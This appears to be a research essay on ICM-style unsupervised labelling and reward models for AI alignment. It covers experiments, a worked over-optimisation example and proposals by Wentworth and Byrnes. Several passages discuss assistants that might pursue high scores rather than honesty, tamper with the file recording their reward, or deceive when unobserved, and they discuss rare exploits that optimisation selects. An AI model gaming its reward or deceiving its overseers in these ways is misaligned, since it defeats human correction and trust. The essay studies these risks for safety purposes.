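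Steven Byrnes made a similar proposal in 2023 for AI systems that learn in roughly the way the brain does. Researchers would find the internal activity that corresponds to a concept such as human flourishing and assign it a very high value, so that the system would favour plans involving it. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), Byrnes still lists this as one of two "sketchy plans". The other is to give the system a reward function inspired by human social instincts.

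All these proposals need the model to have the right concept and people to identify it correctly. Wentworth and Byrnes would then make the concept a goal directly, whereas ICM would only use it to score outputs and rely on training to shape the model's goals.

### An assistant trained on a model's own labels

Wen and colleagues tried the reward-based approach with Claude 4 Sonnet, but with a single general instruction instead of a constitution. For each of 5,000 pairs of responses, the base model labelled the claim "Output A is more helpful, harmless, and honest than Output B". They used the version of ICM designed for long inputs, which starts with the base model's own prediction for every pair instead of a few random labels. This gives the most salient concept an initial advantage.

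The researchers fine-tuned the base model on these labels to make a reward model. For comparison, they trained a second reward model on human labels of the quality Anthropic uses for its commercial models. They used each reward model to train an assistant for 250,000 episodes, each a scored attempt at a maths, coding or instruction-following task. Both assistants then answered the prompts from RewardBench, and a reward model based on Claude 4 Opus, a larger Anthropic model, scored their answers.

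On average, the two assistants scored about the same. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on maths and code, perhaps because, as Wen and colleagues suggest, human labels are especially good on tasks with clear answers. It also learned faster, about 2.5 times as fast on two categories of chat prompts. But faster learning doesn't show that the reward was better. The labels came from the same base model the assistant started from, so the reward may have favoured distinctions the model could already make easily, whether or not they were the right ones.

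The tie is surprising because the reward model trained on ICM's labels was the less accurate of the two on RewardBench. One possible explanation for the tie is that RewardBench measures accuracy on a fixed set of responses, while reinforcement learning depends on how a reward model scores the assistant's own responses. The judge may also have missed differences between the assistants.

In an earlier version of the experiment, described in their original blog post, Wen and colleagues used a reward model based on Claude 3 Haiku to train an assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The reward model was more accurate than its human-supervised counterpart, and a Claude 3.5 Sonnet preference model preferred the resulting assistant. The advantage disappeared in the later experiment with a more capable model, although the judge had also changed.

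How much the tie shows depends on the judge. A reward model based on Claude 4 Opus should notice unhelpful or unsafe answers, and because it is larger, it may recognise mistakes that the assistants' own reward models miss. There are several things it probably cannot detect:

- **Shared errors.** Anthropic developed all the models involved. If they all tend to mistake a confident tone for honesty, the judge will give a high score to the very answers that exploit this.
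- **Errors that people miss.** Wen and colleagues do not say how Anthropic trained the judge. If it learned from human preferences, it may have learned to like convincing but false answers. It may also favour the assistant trained on human labels, in which case the tie understates how well ICM did.
- **Behaviour in other situations.** The judge scored answers to benchmark prompts. It did not see what the assistants would do in a long task, or when they had something to gain from deceiving a user.

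Researchers could check maths answers against known solutions and check code by running it. No such outside check exists for most of what people mean by "helpful, harmless, and honest".

### Four premises and how well they hold

The argument for rewards of this kind rests on four premises:

1. The base model represents the value that people have in mind.
2. The labels follow this value and not a rival concept.
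3. The reward model's scores still follow it on the new kinds of output that training produces.
4. People can separately supply whatever is personal or contested.

If all four are true, training will favour outputs that people have good reason to value. The reward can fail if even one is false.

There is good evidence that models represent widely shared norms, but weaker evidence that they represent other human values. For example, Alizadeh and colleagues found that ICM with the smaller Llama model was only 60% accurate on the utilitarian part of ETHICS. A reward with that accuracy would push training in the wrong direction in two out of five comparisons. On ETHICS as a whole, ICM's labels were also less accurate than models fine-tuned on human labels, although fine-tuning on ICM's labels closed this gap on most tasks.

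The premise about rival concepts has the most direct evidence against it. Most of the methods Canavan and colleagues tested on political statements produced labels that followed a political position rather than accuracy. A developer who trained a reward model on those labels would reward that position while believing the model rewarded accuracy, and nothing in the training process would reveal the mistake. Canavan and colleagues did not test ICM itself.

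In a test that bears on new kinds of output, their study also measured how well different methods could tell safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones when 50%, 99% or 100% of the unlabelled training examples were safe. When 99% or 100% were safe, no method trained on them ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one more than 75% of the time. A probe trained instead on labelled comparisons of numbers did so 87% of the time with the larger Llama model, but only 67% of the time with the smaller one.

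A similar test with maths solutions gave more mixed results. Compared with CCS and PCA probes trained on a balanced set, those trained only on incorrect solutions did at least as well, but those trained only on correct solutions did significantly worse. In both tests, performance fell when the training examples were all good. An assistant's training data could realistically look like this, because its early outputs may be mostly harmless. Reinforcement learning can later lead the assistant to a harmful strategy unlike anything in the 5,000 pairs, and the reward model may not classify that strategy as harmful. These experiments used probes and prompts rather than fine-tuned reward models, which might perform better.

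The sun-poem test shows that personal and contested values have to come from outside the model, and the persona experiments show that a group's name is sometimes enough. The practical difficulty is knowing what is missing. A person who likes poems about the sun can say so, but may not realise that the reward leaves out something they take for granted.

Rewards based on human labels have to pass the same tests, and ICM only has to do better than they do. Raters can misunderstand a value or mistake polish for quality, and a reward model trained on their choices can also fail on unfamiliar outputs. But ICM's mistakes, unlike a rater's, come from concepts that the assistant shares. If the base model treats confidence as honesty, the reward model will favour confident answers, and an assistant built on the same base model can already write them.

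### How optimisation enlarges a small error

An example with invented numbers shows what happens when labels partly follow a rival concept. Give every output a score V for the intended value, say honesty, and a score F for a rival feature, say a confident tone. Among the outputs a model normally produces, the two are unrelated, and each follows a standard normal distribution, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward is

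reward = 0.6 · V + 0.8 · F

This also has a standard deviation of 1, because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. In a random pair of outputs, the one with the higher reward has the higher V with probability ½ + arcsin(0.6)/π, or about 70%. That is close to the 68% accuracy of the model trained on ICM's labels for Alpaca, so a reward this accurate would not look unusual.

Suppose the model produces 100 outputs and we keep the one with the highest reward. The highest of 100 standard normal values averages about 2.5, so the chosen output's V averages about 0.6 × 2.5 = 1.5 and its F about 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.0. A personal preference that is missing from the reward, and unrelated to V and F, stays at 0 on average. Choosing by V alone would have raised V by about 2.5 on average.

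The selection has still made the output more honest. Whether the result is good depends on what a large amount of F does. A slightly more confident tone may do almost no harm, while extreme confidence could mislead people badly. To represent this, let the net benefit be V − 0.2 · F², so that the harm grows with the square of F. The averages are then:

| Outputs to choose from | Intended value V | Rival feature F | Missing preference | Net benefit |
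|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 10,000 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.9 | 3.9 | 0 | −0.2 |

As the number of outputs to choose from grows, the net benefit rises and then falls, and choosing from a million outputs is no better than taking one at random. Researchers call this over-optimisation. The reward keeps rising and its accuracy on ordinary pairs is still 70%, so neither can be used to decide when to stop. Reinforcement learning also favours high-scoring attempts, though it is not the same as choosing the best of many outputs, and the assistants in the experiment made 250,000 attempts.

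The score for the missing preference stays at 0 only because the example assumes that the preference is unrelated to the reward. If someone likes short answers and long ones tend to get higher rewards, selecting by reward will produce answers that person likes less. With a correlation of −0.3 between preference and reward, choosing the highest-reward output of 100 lowers the preference score by about 0.75.

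More labels from the same source do not fix the problem, because a rival feature affects the labels in the same way every time. A model trained on a larger dataset only learns that feature more thoroughly. If the 0.8 in the formula instead multiplied random noise from careless raters, averaging many ratings of each output would remove most of the noise and leave V.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* describes the same danger. A small difference between what people want and what a model's coherence measures changes the optimality gap only slightly, so it has a modest effect on accuracy. But its effect on alignment can be arbitrarily large if people rely on a bias in the model, such as one towards human-readable text, to keep its behaviour acceptable. Optimisation can then make the text completely unreadable. Tianyi Qiu and colleagues sometimes saw text become unnatural after many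 rounds of searching for coherence, although it still scored well on automated benchmarks.

A small change to the example shows why a reward's accuracy on random pairs doesn't limit how much harm a rare trick can do. Suppose that one output in 10,000 contains a trick that gives it an F of 100. These outputs lower the reward's accuracy on random pairs by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, but each has a reward of about 80, far above any ordinary output. Choosing the output with the highest reward therefore selects a trick about 1% of the time when there are 100 outputs, and about 63% of the time when there are 10,000.

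Qiu and colleagues also suggest why coherence may be harder to exploit than other rewards. A deceptive answer can look plausible alone, but they argue, without proof, that making it plausible alongside many related answers amounts to telling the truth. Even if they are right, an assistant trained in the usual way would not benefit much, because a reward model scores each response separately. ICM checks only whether the labels in the training set fit together, and does so before the assistant writes any answers.

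Their remedies are to stop the search early, use fewer unlabelled questions, or search less aggressively. In their experiment with a small chat model, generating half of the new answers from the original prompt, without the latest round of answers, made collapse less common. Developers who use reinforcement learning often similarly penalise the assistant for departing too far from the original model. All these remedies give up some of the possible gain to make collapse less likely, and people can find the best stopping point only if they can measure the property they want.

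### Understanding a value and caring about it

A reward model that always scores honest answers above dishonest ones has captured the concept of honesty, but the assistant trained with it is a different model. Training has only made the assistant more likely to produce high-scoring outputs. The assistant may have come to value honesty, or it may be trying to get high scores or to please whoever is watching. All three aims lead to honest answers as long as the reward model is scoring them and detects every lie.

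An assistant that aims to be honest and one that aims for a high score behave differently when they can raise their score by tampering with the reward model, or when they know that nobody will check their work. Understanding honesty does not determine what an assistant will do in these situations, since a fraudster also needs to understand honesty well to predict what an honest person would say.

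Most of the evidence for ICM concerns understanding, since accurate labels show that a base model can recognise a value. In the assistant experiment, a model trained on such labels also gave good answers to ordinary prompts, but it would do so with any of the three aims. A more informative experiment would give the assistant a chance to earn a high score dishonestly, for example by editing the file that records it. If the assistant didn't cheat, that would be some evidence that it has an aim beyond a high score, though weaker evidence if it could tell it was being tested.

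*How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* tries to close this gap. If researchers could set the goal of a system's internal search by hand, they would not have to hope that training instilled it. Wentworth accepts that researchers would still have to choose the right goal, and that aiming a superintelligent system at "not-quite-the-right-target" would be fatal. The worked example shows why a small error in the target could matter so much, since a stronger search pushes the wrong part of the target further.

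Commenters on Wentworth's post also questioned whether AI systems contain a search process that researchers could redirect. One noted that the chess program Stockfish searches quickly because it relies on detailed knowledge of which positions lead to a win. Most of that knowledge would be useless if its goal were instead to have as many pawns as possible. An AI system redirected towards human values might likewise pursue them much less effectively than the goal it was trained for. Wentworth replied that people take on unfamiliar tasks all the time, so human minds at least seem to have a general process that can serve many goals.

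Byrnes's version also faces the problem of rival concepts. Researchers might look for the concept of human flourishing by recording a system's internal activity while it processes a video of someone saying "human flourishing". As Byrnes recognises, they could instead find the concept of a person saying those words. A system that valued this concept would have fully adopted the wrong goal.

### What people can add

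A written constitution gives the model more guidance than a general request for good answers, but it does not guarantee the right interpretation, as the labels for political statements show. Principles can also have several reasonable meanings. "Respect the user's autonomy" could mean doing what the user asks, or not trying to manipulate them. The two readings give the same result for most everyday requests but differ when, for instance, a user asks for help with a decision they will probably regret. ICM could label all the pairs consistently under either reading.

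This is why Wen and colleagues want people to check the interpretation. Random checks can easily miss a rare disagreement between two readings, but a person who has thought of both can write a pair on which the readings differ and tell them apart with a single check. Random checks are still useful for finding readings that nobody has thought of.

Developers also have to decide how much each principle counts. Labels produced separately for honesty and kindness do not show which should win when they conflict. That decision has to come from people, as does anything personal. In the worked example, suppose a person's missing preference gets a weight of 0.5 in the reward:

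reward = 0.6 · V + 0.8 · F + 0.5 · preference

Choosing the best of 100 outputs now raises the preference by about 1.1, while the gain in V falls from 1.5 to 1.3. The person gets most of what they wanted with little loss of the intended value. But F still rises by 1.8, because adding a preference does not remove the rival.

For values that differ between groups, ICM's persona labels could supply part of the reward. Mahbub and colleagues found that these labels usually helped a model answer as a group would. With the larger Llama model, however, the labels brought no significant gain for Nigeria, Russia or American Independents, and results for Brazil got worse. With the smallest model, they did more harm than good on three of the four datasets. The researchers left personas for individuals to future work. They also used the labels only in a prompt, not as rewards, so nobody knows how well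 a persona's values would hold up under strong optimisation.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* proposes measuring coherence with a model that already has good values, which would assign deceptive behaviour a low probability and therefore a low score. This moves the problem to an earlier stage, because someone first has to produce such a model and confirm that its values are good. The method may also be less accurate with such a model. Qiu and colleagues tested whether chat models with higher Chatbot Arena ratings gave more coherent answers, using eight chat models and measuring coherence with models of different types and sizes. As the measuring models got larger, the match between coherence and ratings improved most for base models, less for models trained to reason, and least for ordinary chat models. The ratings record what visitors like, so they are only a rough guide to accuracy,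 and eight models is a small sample.

Targeted human checks, such as the four corrections that raised accuracy for Nigeria, have worked best so far. Those corrections went to the labels about which ICM was least certain. A reward model also needs checks on cases where it is confidently wrong, because optimisation exploits them. The natural place to look for these cases is among the outputs with the highest scores.

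The worked example suggests that this could work with few checks. If the reward measured only V, the highest-scoring of 100 outputs would have an average V of 2.5. With the rival feature included, the average is 1.5. Individual outputs vary around that average with a standard deviation of about 0.8, so judging ten of them, each the highest-scoring of its own 100, would usually reveal the shortfall. Developers would have to repeat the check during training because the highest-scoring outputs change.

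The calculation assumes that people can judge V correctly. Where they cannot, AI critics may help by pointing out errors that people then recognise. Human review, with or without AI critics, would not catch a reward that has learned to predict what people will believe, like the human-simulating reporter in the diamond example. Its highest-scoring outputs would be those that reviewers found most convincing, so reviewers would rate them highly too.
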